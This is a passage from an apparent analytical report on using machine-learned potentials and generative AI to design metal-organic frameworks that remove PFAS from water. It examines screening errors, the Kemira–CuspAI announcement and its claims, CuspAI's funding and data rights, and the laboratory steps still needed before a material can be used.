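All these methods depend on the potential that supplies the energies. Classical potentials use fixed formulas. For the attraction and repulsion between two uncharged atoms at a distance r, the usual one is:

E = 4ε × [(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

The first term is the steep repulsion when the atoms get too close, and the second is their weaker attraction at longer range. Each pair of elements has its own strength ε and size σ, and a separate term accounts for electric charges. The formula takes almost no time to calculate, so a computer can use it to screen many thousands of frameworks.

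The most widely used classical potential for MOFs is the Universal Force Field (UFF), which dates from 1992 and was not designed for MOFs. Kraß, Huang and Moosavi point out that metals are a particular weakness. A copper atom needs different bond angles depending on how many neighbours it has, and a fixed formula covers only the arrangements someone entered by hand. Classical potentials also tend to do badly where a molecule binds directly to an exposed metal atom, which is one way a MOF can hold the head of a PFAS molecule.

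A machine-learned potential replaces the formula with a neural network. The network is usually trained on data from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that is much more accurate than UFF but too slow for thousands of large frameworks. It is slower than a classical formula but far faster than DFT. *Efficient Implementation of Monte Carlo Algorithms on Graphical Processing Units* reports that, in one comparison with experiment, a machine-learned potential predicted carbon dioxide uptake in a magnesium MOF much better than a traditional force field.

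Kraß and Moosavi, who also worked on the GLASS crystal generator, tested more than 20 machine-learned potentials with Huang. Their main set contained 83 MOFs, 7 covalent organic frameworks and 10 zeolites, which are porous minerals. They first used each potential to find the most stable shape of each framework. With the two best potentials, eSEN-OAM and orb-v3-omat, 89% of the frameworks ended within 10% of the volume that DFT gives. The share was 62% for UFF4MOF, a version of UFF adapted to MOFs, and only 39% for the worst machine-learned potential.

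They then simulated the atoms' motion for 50 trillionths of a second at room temperature. Many frameworks collapsed under UFF4MOF because it had no values for how their metal atoms bond, while the best machine-learned potentials kept most of them intact. The training data mattered more than the network's design. Potentials did better when trained on distorted structures as well as stable ones.

Accuracy varied a lot with the property. For heat capacity, which the researchers checked on 231 frameworks, the best potential was off by 2.3% on average. For stiffness, even the best were off by more than 20%. In an earlier check on just four well-known MOFs, the potentials ranked differently, with a specialised one first and UFF second. Good results on a few familiar frameworks are therefore weak evidence about new ones, such as CuspAI's designs.

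The adsorption part of the test covered only carbon dioxide and water in 26 MOFs, over 40% of which had exposed metal atoms. Two general-purpose potentials, MatterSim and eSEN-OAM, predicted the interaction energies better than both UFF and a potential trained specifically for this task. That is encouraging for predicting how water interacts with materials meant to capture PFAS, but the test included neither PFAS nor the UMA potential.

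### Why traces of PFAS in water are hard to simulate

A fairly large simulation might contain 10,000 water molecules in a box less than 7 nanometres wide. Adding a single PFOS molecule gives a concentration of about 2.8 grams per litre, 700 million times the US limit, so directly simulating a realistic sample of drinking water is infeasible.

PFAS molecules almost never meet at trace concentrations, so researchers only need to calculate how much the free energy changes when one molecule moves from plain water into a water-filled pore. This change gives the binding constant K, which can be used in the Langmuir equation to predict uptake at any low concentration. Researchers usually calculate the free energy change by simulating the molecule in both places and gradually switching off its interactions with its surroundings.

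K depends on a small difference between two large energies. Removing a small organic ion from water takes roughly 300 kilojoules per mole, and removing it from a wet pore takes a similar amount. A 2% error in either energy is 6 kilojoules per mole, enough to change K more than tenfold. If the potential has similar errors in both places, they partly cancel, but they may not, because water confined in a pore behaves differently from water in a glass.

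Trial insertion works poorly here because liquid water almost never has a gap large enough for PFOS. Water in a narrow pore may also rearrange too slowly for the simulation to capture. Classical potentials normally keep chemical bonds fixed, so they cannot model the head of a PFAS molecule displacing an ion bonded to a metal node, the exchange that made MOF-808 take up so much PFBS. Machine-learned potentials can represent bonds breaking, but many have no separate term for the long-range attraction between charges, which matters for ions. Researchers must also decide how many hydrogen ions the framework carries at the water's pH and which other ions to include.

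Large searches usually avoid these problems by simulating single molecules in dry frameworks. They treat water as a competing gas and compare how strongly the framework attracts each molecule on its own. This is fast enough for thousands of structures, but it omits the energy needed to remove PFAS from the water and water from the pore.

### A search for frameworks that capture PFBA

Zhang, Bonakala and colleagues carried out such a search and published every step in March 2026 in *High-Throughput Computational Exploration of MOFs for Short-Chain PFAS Removal*. They work at the University of Montpellier and at Matlantis, a Tokyo company whose simulation platform they used. They targeted PFBA, the four-carbon carboxylic acid that carbon filters remove poorly. PFBA is close in size to PFBS but has a different head group. They searched a database of existing structure files and used no generative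 model.

| Step | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Database prepared for simulation | 18,559 |
| Narrowest passage at least 0.4 nanometres wide | 13,305 |
| Weak attraction to water | 2,553 |
| Strong binding of PFBA and high selectivity over water | 174 |
| No rare-earth metals | 156 |
| Published evidence on synthesis and water stability | 6 |
| Recalculation with a machine-learned potential | 4 |

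The researchers first removed frameworks with pores narrower than 0.4 nanometres, because PFBA is about 0.46 nanometres across and would struggle to enter them. For the rest, they estimated how strongly each framework attracts water by simulating the insertion of water molecules at random positions (500,000 steps per simulation at 25 °C, using rigid frameworks and the UFF force field). They discarded any framework whose Henry coefficient for water, a measure of this attraction, was above a set limit, because water would occupy the places where PFBA should bind. This second filter removed four out of five.

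They then calculated the heat released when PFBA binds, and divided PFBA's Henry coefficient by water's to get a selectivity. To pass, a framework had to release more than 70 kilojoules per mole and have a selectivity above 100 million. The 174 that passed tended to have small pores and little empty space. Across all 2,553 frameworks, binding was weaker in those with more empty space or more surface area, so the large internal surfaces MOFs are known for were no advantage.

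That finding seems to conflict with the groundwater trial in which NU-1000, with its wide channels, removed far more charged PFAS than UiO-66. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues appear to have modelled PFBA with its acidic hydrogen attached, since they describe hydrogen bonds from its acid group to oxygen atoms in the framework. In drinking water nearly all PFBA has lost that hydrogen, so it would not bind in the same way.

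The step from 156 structures to 6 relied on published work. Chemists had already made all six, and earlier studies had shown that five were stable in water. The sixth, an iron framework called Fe-CFA-6, belongs to a family that generally resists water. CuspAI could not apply this filter to new frameworks, because nobody has published how to make them or whether they survive in water, so it would have to predict both.

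For the final step, Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculations for the six with the machine-learned potential and let the frameworks change shape around the molecules. The selectivities fell sharply:

| Material | Selectivity for PFBA over water, UFF | Same, machine-learned potential | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fe-CFA-6 | 650 million | 130,000 | 5,000 times |
| ZnCID-25 | 130 million | 17,000 | 7,600 times |
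| BUT-55 | 280 million | 9,500 | 29,000 times |
| Aluminium fumarate | 1.3 billion | 7,100 | 180,000 times |
| MIL-53-Al | 1.1 billion | 600 | 1.8 million times |
| STA-15 | 910 billion | 0.0046 | 200 trillion times |

STA-15, an aluminophosphate rather than a MOF, fell from first place to last when the researchers switched from UFF to the better potential. Its calculated selectivity with UFF was 910 billion, but with the better potential it attracted water about 200 times as strongly as it attracted PFBA. MIL-53-Al shrank by a third when water entered it. Experiments had already shown this, but a rigid simulation cannot. The researchers dropped both materials. Among the remaining four, aluminium fumarate fell from first to last.

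UFF was more accurate for PFBA than for water. Its binding energies for PFBA differed from the new ones by at most 17 kilojoules per mole, and the researchers consider it good enough for a first estimate of PFBA affinity. That conclusion is generous, because a difference of 17 kilojoules per mole changes the affinity by a factor of nearly 1,000. By the new figures, none of the six would have reached the selectivity of 100 million that the search originally required.

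The search could also have missed good frameworks. UFF had excluded more than 10,000 because they seemed to attract water too strongly, but its errors turned out to be larger for water. Only six structures went through the better calculation, so any that UFF had wrongly rejected were never reconsidered. Running that calculation on more structures, including some of the rejects, would have shown how often this happened.

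The study includes no laboratory test of the four finalists. These known frameworks look worth trying for PFBA, but their exact ranking means little.

### What energy errors do to a shortlist

An error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in the binding energy changes the predicted affinity by a factor of ten at 25 °C. A filter expected to last a year could then last five weeks, or ten years if the error goes the other way.

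Errors of this size are normal. Zhang and colleagues found that the binding energies of PFBA from their machine-learned potential differed from the DFT values by 6.0 to 7.8 kilojoules per mole. They describe this as good agreement, and it is only 5 to 9% of the binding energy, but it changes the predicted affinity by a factor of 11 to 23. DFT's own errors relative to experiment add to this.

An error that is the same for every framework does not change their ranking. For five of the six materials, the potential made the binding too weak by similar amounts, so their order would hardly change. For Fe-CFA-6, it made the binding too strong. The error therefore favors Fe-CFA-6 over ZnCID-25, the runner-up, by about 14 kilojoules per mole, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 in affinity. Fe-CFA-6 is about eight times as selective as ZnCID-25, so this error could account for the whole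 lead.

Choosing the top few designs from a long list makes the problem worse, even when the prediction errors are random and average out to zero. A design can rank near the top because it is good, because its prediction was too high, or both. The larger the errors are relative to the real differences between designs, the further the chosen designs tend to fall short of their predictions.

Suppose that real binding strength follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the 5,000 designs, and that the prediction errors are independent of it and follow another bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of the real values and e that of the errors, the expected real advantage of a design over the average is:

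real advantage = predicted advantage × s² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are equal, the fraction is one half, so the 20 designs with the best predictions would have, on average, half their predicted advantage.

With 5.7 kilojoules per mole for both s and e, the top 20 of 5,000 designs would appear to bind about 24 kilojoules per mole more strongly than the average design, but their real advantage would be about 12. Because affinity depends exponentially on energy, their predicted affinity would be about 15,000 times that of the average design, while their typical real affinity would be about 120 times.

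That is still far better than picking 20 designs at random, but the shortlist would include only four or five of the 20 designs that actually bind most strongly. The shortlist would keep 80% of its predicted advantage if the errors were half as large as the real differences, and 20% if they were twice as large.

CuspAI's situation may be better or worse than this example. The companies have not published the size of their errors or the rule they used to choose the 20. If the 5,000 designs had already passed a filter for strong binding, they probably differ less from one another than unfiltered designs would, which makes the errors larger relative to those differences. Steering the generator towards high predictions would add to the overestimates. But the final choice may also have depended on cost, stability and ease of synthesis, which would make it less sensitive to errors in binding energy.

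Recalculating the 20 with a different, more accurate method would correct many of the inflated predictions, as it did in Montpellier. This recalculation helps most when CuspAI runs it on more designs than the company plans to keep.

This uncertainty is also a good reason to develop 20 candidates instead of one. If each had an independent 10% chance of working, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would work. But if most of the 20 shared the same node or functional group, their chances would not be independent, because a single mistake about that part could make nearly all of them fail. The companies have not said how different the 20 are from one another.

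## The May 2026 announcement and what followed

Kemira released the results of its project with CuspAI on 21 May 2026, under a headline calling them an "Industry-First Breakthrough". The results were computer designs for about 20 materials that the companies thought worth developing. In July, as it raised $450 million, CuspAI described the same designs in stronger terms. As of early December, neither company appears to have published a laboratory result for any of the materials.

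### The statement of 21 May

Kemira's press release gives the counts for each stage of the search but no crystal structure, predicted capacity or predicted selectivity for any design.

Chad Edwards, who runs CuspAI, said that Kemira had brought a pressing environmental problem and that "in six months our partnership delivered". Antti Salminen, Kemira's chief executive, said the company now had "a credible path toward a next-generation PFAS remediation product". Sampo Lahtinen, Kemira's head of research and innovation, said the two teams had made sure every candidate "was evaluated against real industrial requirements".

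Lahtinen's remark is the most informative of the three. Kemira's brief covered water stability, cost and ease of synthesis as well as PFAS removal. If the teams scored every candidate on all of these, the shortlist doesn't depend on binding strength alone, so errors in the binding energies matter less. But the companies published no scores, and the cost and durability of a MOF that nobody has made can only be predicted.

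The companies also reported "new functional group chemistries" that might lead to other adsorption products, but did not name the groups. These chemistries could be the most practical result of the project, because Kemira might not need a MOF to use them. Chemists can attach a group that binds PFAS to polymer beads or activated carbon, and manufacturers already make both by the tonne. But in a MOF, some of the binding comes from the shape of the pore around the group, so a group that holds PFBS firmly in a narrow channel may bind it much less strongly on the irregular surface of a carbon grain.

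The companies promised "further development and testing" in the next phase, but did not give a schedule, a budget or the name of a laboratory. They were also planning projects on other classes of material under a framework agreement, a contract that sets general terms so that each new project needs less negotiation. Kemira's willingness to continue is modest evidence in the project's favour, because it had presumably seen the designs and their predicted properties, which outsiders have not, and had no obvious reason to spend more on designs it thought worthless.

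The statement describes PFAS as "subject to tightening regulation" and cites the 2024 US limits. But after the EPA's proposal three days earlier, US regulation of GenX and PFBS was more likely to loosen than to tighten.

### The claim to be first

The companies called theirs the "first commercial partnership to apply generative AI end-to-end" to designing materials for PFAS removal. The claim depends on its qualifiers. Without "PFAS", it would be open to challenge from CuspAI's earlier work, because the company had said in March 2025 that a speciality chemicals company was making prototypes of CuspAI's first designs. Without "generative", it would be open to challenge from the search for PFBA adsorbents by Zhang and colleagues, which involved a company, Matlantis, and appeared two months before the announcement.

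The claim, with all its qualifiers, is plausible. None of the eight AI models for MOFs that Duan and colleagues compared was aimed at a pollutant in water, and there seems to be no public record of an earlier commercial project of this exact kind. However, a chemicals company could have run one privately and would have had little reason to announce it.

In the next sentence of the statement, the companies wrote that academic groups and technology companies had "explored AI for materials screening", whereas their own project designed new structures from scratch. This claim is weaker than the previous one because the contrast holds only for PFAS and undersells the earlier research. Fu and colleagues published a generative model for whole MOFs in 2023, and the company Orbital published Mofasa five months before Kemira's announcement.

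The companies added that no previous collaboration had delivered candidates "at this scale and speed". Outsiders can't check this claim, because other groups count different things.

### What "end-to-end" covered

Read literally, "end-to-end" applies only to the design of the materials, meaning that AI generated the structures, predicted their properties and helped narrow them to a shortlist. This reading fits what the companies have disclosed. It also distinguishes the project from one in which chemists use a generative model to suggest a few linkers and do the rest by older methods.

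In a July statement that North American Clean Energy reprinted, CuspAI described a full discovery cycle as running from generative design through simulation and synthesis planning to "coordinated experimental validation". In May the Kemira project had not completed that last step, and the companies did not mention any synthesis plans.

The groups that built MOFGen and the building-block-aware model had already gone further and made a few of their designs in the laboratory. Neither group was working on PFAS, and both chose what to make from a large number of designs, so their results are weak evidence of CuspAI's chances. But they show that a group can make AI-generated designs in the laboratory before it announces the project.

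### "Novel" and the dispute over GNoME

The companies called all 5,000 or more designs novel but did not name the database they had compared them with or say how different two structures had to be to count as different. The claim is still probably true in the narrow sense, because there are so many possible organic linkers that a generator rarely produces one that chemists have already used, as Šimkus and colleagues found with Mofasa.

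Novelty of this kind is easy to achieve, which is the main lesson of the argument over Google DeepMind's GNoME. In November 2023 DeepMind announced that GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new inorganic crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising targets for synthesis. It released the structures of those 380,000 so other scientists could look through them.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, did so in 2024. They found that many entries were minor variations on known compounds and that thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules out almost any practical use. They wrote that they found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". They also preferred to call the entries proposed compounds rather than "materials", because in their view a compound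 is a material only if it does something useful.

DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that GNoME can identify stable crystals, but weaker evidence that it can discover new ones, because the chemists made those crystals without its help. It also doesn't address the complaint about usefulness, because a stable crystal may have no application.

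A related dispute concerned the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made more than 40 new compounds, from targets chosen with the help of computed data that included DeepMind's. A group led by Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton examined each product and concluded that none was new. They argued that about two-thirds were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had given each element fixed positions, which made known compounds appear new.

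Similar errors are possible with MOFs. Replacing one hydrogen atom on the linker of UiO-66 with fluorine gives a different structure file, but a chemist would consider the result a variant of UiO-66. A framework with two linkers mixed at random could appear in a list of designs many times, once for each ordered arrangement of the linkers. If CuspAI's 5,000 designs are largely a few frameworks with different groups attached, they are far less varied than 5,000 distinct frameworks would be.

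The obvious place to check whether a material is new is the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds more than 1.4 million measured structures of organic and metal-organic crystals. The result depends on what counts as the same structure, because a looser matching rule finds more duplicates. *Duplicate dilemma*, an article from the International Union of Crystallography, responds to press reports that duplicates "haunt" such databases by asking how many there are and whether they are necessarily a bad thing.

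Cheetham and Seshadri could make their case only because DeepMind had published its structures, and Kemira and CuspAI have published none. The companies have an ordinary commercial reason to withhold them, since disclosing a design before applying for a patent can destroy the right to one, but outsiders therefore have no way to judge whether the designs are "novel".

### From years to six months

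The companies wrote that they had compressed the discovery process "from years to six months". They did not say how many years, or which earlier project they were comparing it with. The comparison also changed over time. The partnership announcement of July 2025, reprinted by Water Online (2025), stated generally that discovering a material can take up to a decade. Kemira's *Annual Report 2025* describes the partnership as accelerating discovery "from years to months". In July 2026 CuspAI wrote that the process "previously took the customer years", a claim about Kemira's own history.

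That last version would be the most meaningful if Kemira had once searched for a PFAS adsorbent by conventional means and taken, say, three years to find 20 candidates. Neither company has described such a search, and Kemira may never have run one. Its established water business is in coagulants and other treatment chemicals, and it entered activated carbon only in 2024.

The May 2026 announcement came ten months and twelve days after the partnership became public, and the companies gave no start or end date for the six months of work. If the work began as soon as they announced the partnership, it finished in January 2026, four months before they reported it. If it finished just before the May announcement, it began around November 2025. Either timeline would be normal, because companies need time to agree on a specification, exchange data and talk to patent lawyers. But a customer who wants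 to know how long a shortlist would take should probably count the additional four months or so. Compared with a three-year baseline, six months is six times as fast, while the whole period from partnership to announcement is about three and a half times as fast.

The six months produced designs but not a tested material, so the choice of comparison matters more than the dates. Six months is not especially fast compared with other computer searches, since the main run of the carbon dioxide system by Yan and colleagues took three hours on a supercomputer. CuspAI's problem was harder because it involved PFAS in water instead of a gas, and some of the time presumably went into building the tools. The work may well have saved Kemira years, but the published information isn't enough to work out how many.

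### From "priority" to "validated"

On 20 July 2026 CuspAI cited the Kemira project as proof of its "track record" when it launched a research network called the AI Materials Foundry. It changed several of the words used to describe the project, although no one has disclosed any change in the underlying facts.

| | Kemira and CuspAI, May 2026 | CuspAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The search | "Explored" a design space of about 300 trillion structures | Was able to "screen" a space of 300 trillion |
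| The shortlist | Approximately 20 "priority candidates" | "Twenty validated novel candidates" |
| Still to come | "Further development and testing" | "Further testing and validation" |
| The comparison | "From years to six months" | "Previously took the customer years" |

The important change is from "priority" to "validated". A priority candidate is one chosen to be worked on first, while a validated candidate has passed some test, which in chemistry most readers would assume took place in a laboratory. The candidates were still to undergo further "validation" according to the same sentence, so CuspAI may have meant that they had passed its own simulations. Alternatively, Kemira may have made some of them by July and told CuspAI the results, though it would then be odd that CuspAI did not mention this while raising money on its track record.

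Journalists varied in how readily they accepted the companies' claims. Warmington (2026), in *Kemira in PFAS removal first*, wrote that the companies "have claimed a first", and WaterWorld also attributed the claim to them. The companies had written of materials "targeting" PFAS removal, but Pollution Solutions Online's *AI-designed materials could transform PFAS removal from drinking water* (2026) describes materials "capable of removing" PFAS, which nobody had shown.

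### The $450 million round

CuspAI announced its new funding on the same day as the Foundry. Coulter (2026), in *CuspAI lands $450m round to accelerate AI materials discovery*, reports that the venture capital firms Kleiner Perkins and NEA led the round, which valued the company at $2.6 billion, five times its reported value in September 2025. Other investors included Jeff Bezos's family office, the chipmaker AMD's investment arm, and public funds from Britain and the Netherlands. According to the Henry Royce Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for advanced materials, CuspAI had now raised more than $650 million in total.

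The talks were under way at about the time of the Kemira announcement. The Next Web reported in June that the round was in preparation, according to Dina (2026) in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*. CuspAI therefore had a strong interest in presenting the result well that summer, though this doesn't make the result less real.

Kleiner Perkins used the project to explain its investment in CuspAI. In *CuspAI a search engine for materials that don't exist yet*, the firm wrote that the platform "is already working in the field" and gave Kemira as the example, but the 20 candidate designs it described were only moving into development and were not yet in use. The firm also wrote that CuspAI "designs for what can be built", and contrasted it with earlier AI projects that proposed materials no laboratory could make. That may be CuspAI's aim, but the Kemira project is not yet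 evidence for it, because the companies have not reported making any of the 20 designs.

eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* (2026) gave a more careful assessment. It called the PFAS search the company's strongest disclosed project and credited it with reducing an enormous search space "to a manageable laboratory pipeline". It added that the result did not establish the materials' durability, manufacturing cost, readiness for regulators or performance in a treatment plant. It also noted that the announcement of CuspAI's 2025 partnership with the carmaker Hyundai included no finished material or performance data.

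Even the credit eWeek gives is a little generous, because any rule for ranking designs can turn a long list into a short one. The difficult part is choosing 20 designs that work more often than 20 chosen by a simpler method. eWeek comes close to this point when it advises companies to ask AI suppliers for experimental success rates and uncertainty estimates, neither of which CuspAI has published for the Kemira designs.

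### The AI Materials Foundry

The Foundry has more than 45 member organisations, which supply computing, laboratories, data or problems. Nvidia provides the computing infrastructure, Meta contributes its UMA model, and CuspAI's agent MIRA coordinates the work. Most of the industrial members make chips, electronics, cars or chemicals. Kemira is a founding partner and appears to be the only one whose main business is treating water. 3M, once the main manufacturer of PFOS, is also a founding partner.

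The useful part of the network for Kemira's candidates would be its laboratories, which include the Henry Royce Institute, several universities and hte, a German company that runs many experiments in parallel. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, led by Shijing Sun, are building robotic systems that make and analyse materials automatically. Sun also has a separate project with Aron Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, to test AI designs experimentally. The university says the project is needed because most generative models are evaluated only in simulations, so many predicted materials never reach a laboratory. As of May, CuspAI's best-known result had not reached one either. Neither company has said whether any Foundry laboratory is working on the PFAS designs.

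CuspAI says that each partner's data stays protected in a private version of the platform, but also that every validated experimental result "returned through Foundry programmes" will improve CuspAI's own dataset and widen its advantage over competitors. These promises may be hard to reconcile. Perhaps partners can choose what to share, or only CuspAI's own experiments count, but the company hasn't explained. If Kemira's chemists find that 15 of the 20 frameworks cannot be made, the result would be valuable to every group designing MOFs, but it could easily stay inside the two companies.

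### Exclusive rights to crystal data

Alongside the Foundry, CuspAI announced that it had secured "exclusive AI training rights" to two large collections of crystal structures. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, run by FIZ Karlsruhe in Germany, covers substances such as minerals, metals and ceramics. The Cambridge Structural Database covers organic and metal-organic crystals, including MOFs, so it is the relevant one for PFAS adsorbents. A charity, the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), curates it and charges for access.

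The price, duration and scope of these rights are not public. They might apply only to commercial models, or only for a few years. The German partner, FIZ Karlsruhe, described the arrangement more modestly in *ICSD data provide the basis for a new global AI initiative* (2026), calling its database one of CuspAI's key sources of experimental data and not mentioning exclusivity.

CCDC's rules for everyone else have become much stricter. In March 2025, CCDC told customers in *Can I redistribute data from the CSD?* (2025) that a full paid licence let them use the data "in the training of algorithms and models". Under the licence terms in use by August 2026, customers may not train or fine-tune an AI system on the data unless CCDC expressly agrees. They also may not convert the data into a stored index for an AI system to search. They may let an AI system process the data temporarily if the system's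 provider does not train on it.

Those terms define an AI system broadly enough to include any software that processes content by machine learning. The definition would cover both a large generative model and a small neural network that a doctoral student trains to predict which MOFs survive in water. Previously, a paid licence was enough for such a project, but now the student's university would need a separate agreement. CCDC has not linked the new terms to CuspAI and may have tightened them for other reasons. The terms mention protecting the value of the data, a natural concern for a charity that depends on licence fees.

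Academic MOF research may be less affected, because in March 2025 CCDC was offering a separate collection of MOF structures free for non-commercial research under a Creative Commons licence. CuspAI's commercial rivals would still need CCDC's permission, which CCDC could not give if CuspAI's rights are exclusive in the usual sense.

No published protest seems to have appeared by December 2026, although chemists might be expected to object, since they supply the database with structures from their published work. Cozier (2026), writing for the Society of Chemical Industry in *CuspAI's ‘AI Materials Foundry’ aims to fix materials discovery bottleneck*, reported the exclusive rights and quoted only members of the Foundry, all in favour.

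It is unclear how much the data would help with PFAS. A model can learn from more than a million measured structures which metals and linkers form crystals together, which would make its designs more realistic. But a crystal database omits the many combinations that gave a useless powder, and a model would also need those to judge whether a new design can be made. The database also does not record how strongly a framework binds PFBS in tap water. CuspAI has not said when it obtained the rights, so the Kemira designs may not have benefited from the data.

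### The project in December 2026

No synthesis, crystal structure or adsorption measurement for any of the candidates appears to be public. The most recent coverage, BusinessGreen's *How Kemira is harnessing AI to help remove 'forever chemicals'* (2026), is an interview with Lahtinen published on 5 October. The magazine's introduction mentioned the 300 trillion structures and their "potential to tackle" PFAS in water, much as the companies had in May.

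Kemira has meanwhile kept buying businesses that use existing technology. Kemira's *Pre-silent newsletter June 2026* (2026) lists two American acquisitions, AquaBlue and Clear Water Technologies, and an agreement to buy SIDRA Wasserchemie, a coagulant maker. REPUR, the Italian carbon-reactivation company it bought in August, has 21 employees and revenue of just over €5 million, according to Kemira (2026). A material that exists only as a design could not replace carbon for years, and customers need to meet PFAS limits before then, so these purchases don't suggest that Kemira has lost faith in the MOFs. Kemira may have less money to spend than it did, however. It reported in July that cost inflation had weakened its profitability, and development projects with distant returns are easy to cut.

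Six months without news is weak evidence of either success or failure. Making a predicted MOF can take from days with robotic equipment to months by hand, so Kemira could have made several by now or could still be trying to obtain the linkers. The companies might also keep a success private for a while. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so if Kemira or CuspAI filed one around the time of the announcement, the structures would not become public until about November 2027.

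## What the candidates must pass before they can treat water

Kemira and CuspAI have not reported making any of their 20 or so candidates. Before a candidate could treat drinking water, it would have to pass tests of its structure, stability in water, PFAS uptake at nanograms per litre and performance in a column, and then get regulators' approval. According to the *PFAS sorption based technologies guidance* from ITRC, a coalition of US state regulators, novel adsorbents were not yet mature in full-scale PFAS treatment as of September 2025. The best precedent for a new MOF in industry is CALF-20, which captures carbon dioxide and took about nine years to go from first patent to production of several hundred tonnes a year.

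### Making the crystal and proving its structure

A chemist usually has to make the linker first, and for a new design this can be the hardest part. Bicchierai and colleagues made their two selenium-containing linkers by coupling ring fragments with a palladium catalyst and a tin compound. For one of them, the last two steps had yields of 38% and 81%, or about 31% combined. They made less than 0.1 grams of each MOF. Yang and Yu, whose linker is a cheap commodity chemical, got 0.45 grams per batch. Even a quarter-litre pilot column needs more than 100 grams of MOF.

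The chemist then checks the product by X-ray diffraction. Regularly spaced layers in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

λ = 2d × sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers and θ the angle between the beam and the layers. A large single crystal gives enough reflections to locate nearly every atom. Many MOFs form only as powders, whose reflections overlap, so chemists compare the measured pattern with one calculated from the design. Yang and Yu relied on the powder pattern and chemical analysis for their iron MOF, rather than determining its structure from a single crystal. The chemical analysis gave 22.8% iron, against a calculated 23.55%.

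A matching pattern does not show that the pores are open. *Fluorinated pore walls boost PFAS capture in mechanochemically synthesized covalent organic frameworks* (Hoque, Westphalen and colleagues, 2026) compares three frameworks that differ only in whether the linker carries hydrogen, fluorine or methyl groups. All three gave patterns close to the calculated ones, but their surface areas were 262, 1,237 and 592 square metres per gram, respectively. The hydrogen version had the closest match but the smallest area, which the researchers attribute to defects that left parts of it inaccessible. From water with 100 milligrams of PFOA per litre, the fluorinated version removed 48% of the PFOA, the hydrogen version 18% and the methylated version 6.5%.

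Defects affect MOFs as well as these covalent frameworks, so Kemira's chemists would need to measure both diffraction and surface area, and compare the surface area with the value calculated for the ideal crystal. If the two values differ greatly, the predicted PFAS uptake no longer applies to the material they made.

### Stability and leaching

The crystals then have to survive in water. Yu and colleagues give a typical working range of pH 4 to 9 for MOFs, which covers most drinking water. They also report that MOFs kept 85% of their crystallinity after 24 hours at pH 3, compared with more than 95% for covalent frameworks. A 24-hour acid test is useful for rejecting weak materials, but a filter bed is in use for months, in water that may contain chlorine and phosphate.

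How much leaching is acceptable depends on the metal. Yang and Yu's MOF released up to 45 micrograms of iron per litre, well below the 200 that the EU sets for iron in drinking water. The same amount of chromium would exceed the EU limit of 25 micrograms per litre that takes effect in 2036. Leaching also depletes the material. A gram of the iron MOF would lose 1 to 2% of its iron after treating 100 litres if it kept leaching at 29 to 45 micrograms per litre. The rate could be lower in a filter, where water stays for minutes instead of an hour.

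### Uptake at nanograms per litre

The next test uses natural water with PFOS, PFBS and GenX together at realistic concentrations, so that they compete with one another and with everything else in the water. Results at higher concentrations can be misleading. *Graphene oxide with 1-nm-thick adlayer* reports that a coated graphene-oxide adsorbent removed almost all the PFOA within a minute from water containing 0.1 or 1 milligram per litre, but only about 94% at 10 micrograms per litre. That would leave roughly 600 nanograms per litre, 150 times the US limit.

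Measuring such low concentrations is difficult. According to Pumps & Systems' *Testing for PFAS in Drinking Water*, uptake measurements at parts per trillion tend to scatter. PFAS can also stick to the equipment. In *Development of Engineered Metal-Organic Framework (MOF) materials for perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS) Remediation*, Motkuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) prepared tap water with 10 micrograms of PFOS per litre, but every sample of the untreated water measured less than that. They suspect that the polyethylene containers adsorbed some of the PFOS during the more than 60 days before analysis. Without samples of the untreated water, they could have mistaken that loss for uptake by the MOF.

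Candidates also need to be tested in more than one water source. In *Pilot-Scale Water Treatment Efficacy Study of PFAS Removal* (2025), Jarvis, Carra and colleagues tested three existing adsorbents at Cranfield University in England on a polluted groundwater, an upland surface water and a lowland surface water. The groundwater and the upland water had similar amounts of dissolved organic carbon, 2.5 and 2.1 milligrams per litre, but PFAS typically broke through earlier in the upland water. The researchers suggest that the upland water's organic matter is more water-repellent and so competes more strongly with PFAS for the same adsorption sites. A laboratory that controls only for total organic carbon could therefore misjudge a MOF's performance.

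### From powder to grains

MOFs usually form as fine powders, which cannot go straight into a filter. In slow flow, the pressure needed to push water through a bed is inversely proportional to the square of the particle size, so a bed of one-micrometre powder would need about a million times the pressure of a bed of one-millimetre grains. The powder could also wash out into the treated water.

Motkuri and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States turned powder of the chromium MOF MIL-101 into grains. They mixed 8 grams of powder with 0.8 grams of a polymer binder in dichloromethane, dried the mixture, and sieved it to grains of 0.6 to 0.85 millimetres. This yielded about 4.5 grams of usable grains, roughly half of the starting material. The grains kept their crystal structure and lost only a little surface area. The researchers tested the grains' strength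 in flowing distilled water for only six hours, though the material is meant to stay in a vessel for months.

Other methods dilute the MOF more. Dutta and colleagues put 10% MOF-808 by weight into a spongy solid made from fungal chitin. Figures collected by Yu and colleagues put the solid's surface area at about 23 square metres per gram, compared with 1,610 for the pure MOF. The solid still held 355 milligrams of PFOS per gram in concentrated solution. Polymer membranes containing framework particles reject 80 to 95% of PFAS, well below the 99.6% needed to bring 1 microgram of PFOS per litre down to the US limit.

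A candidate can fail at this stage even if its powder worked well. The binder may block pores, swell or leach, and the grains may crumble when the operator reverses the flow to wash the bed. PFAS may also move into the centre of each grain so slowly that the material loses much of the speed advantage that MOF powders show over carbon.

### Column tests and pilot trials

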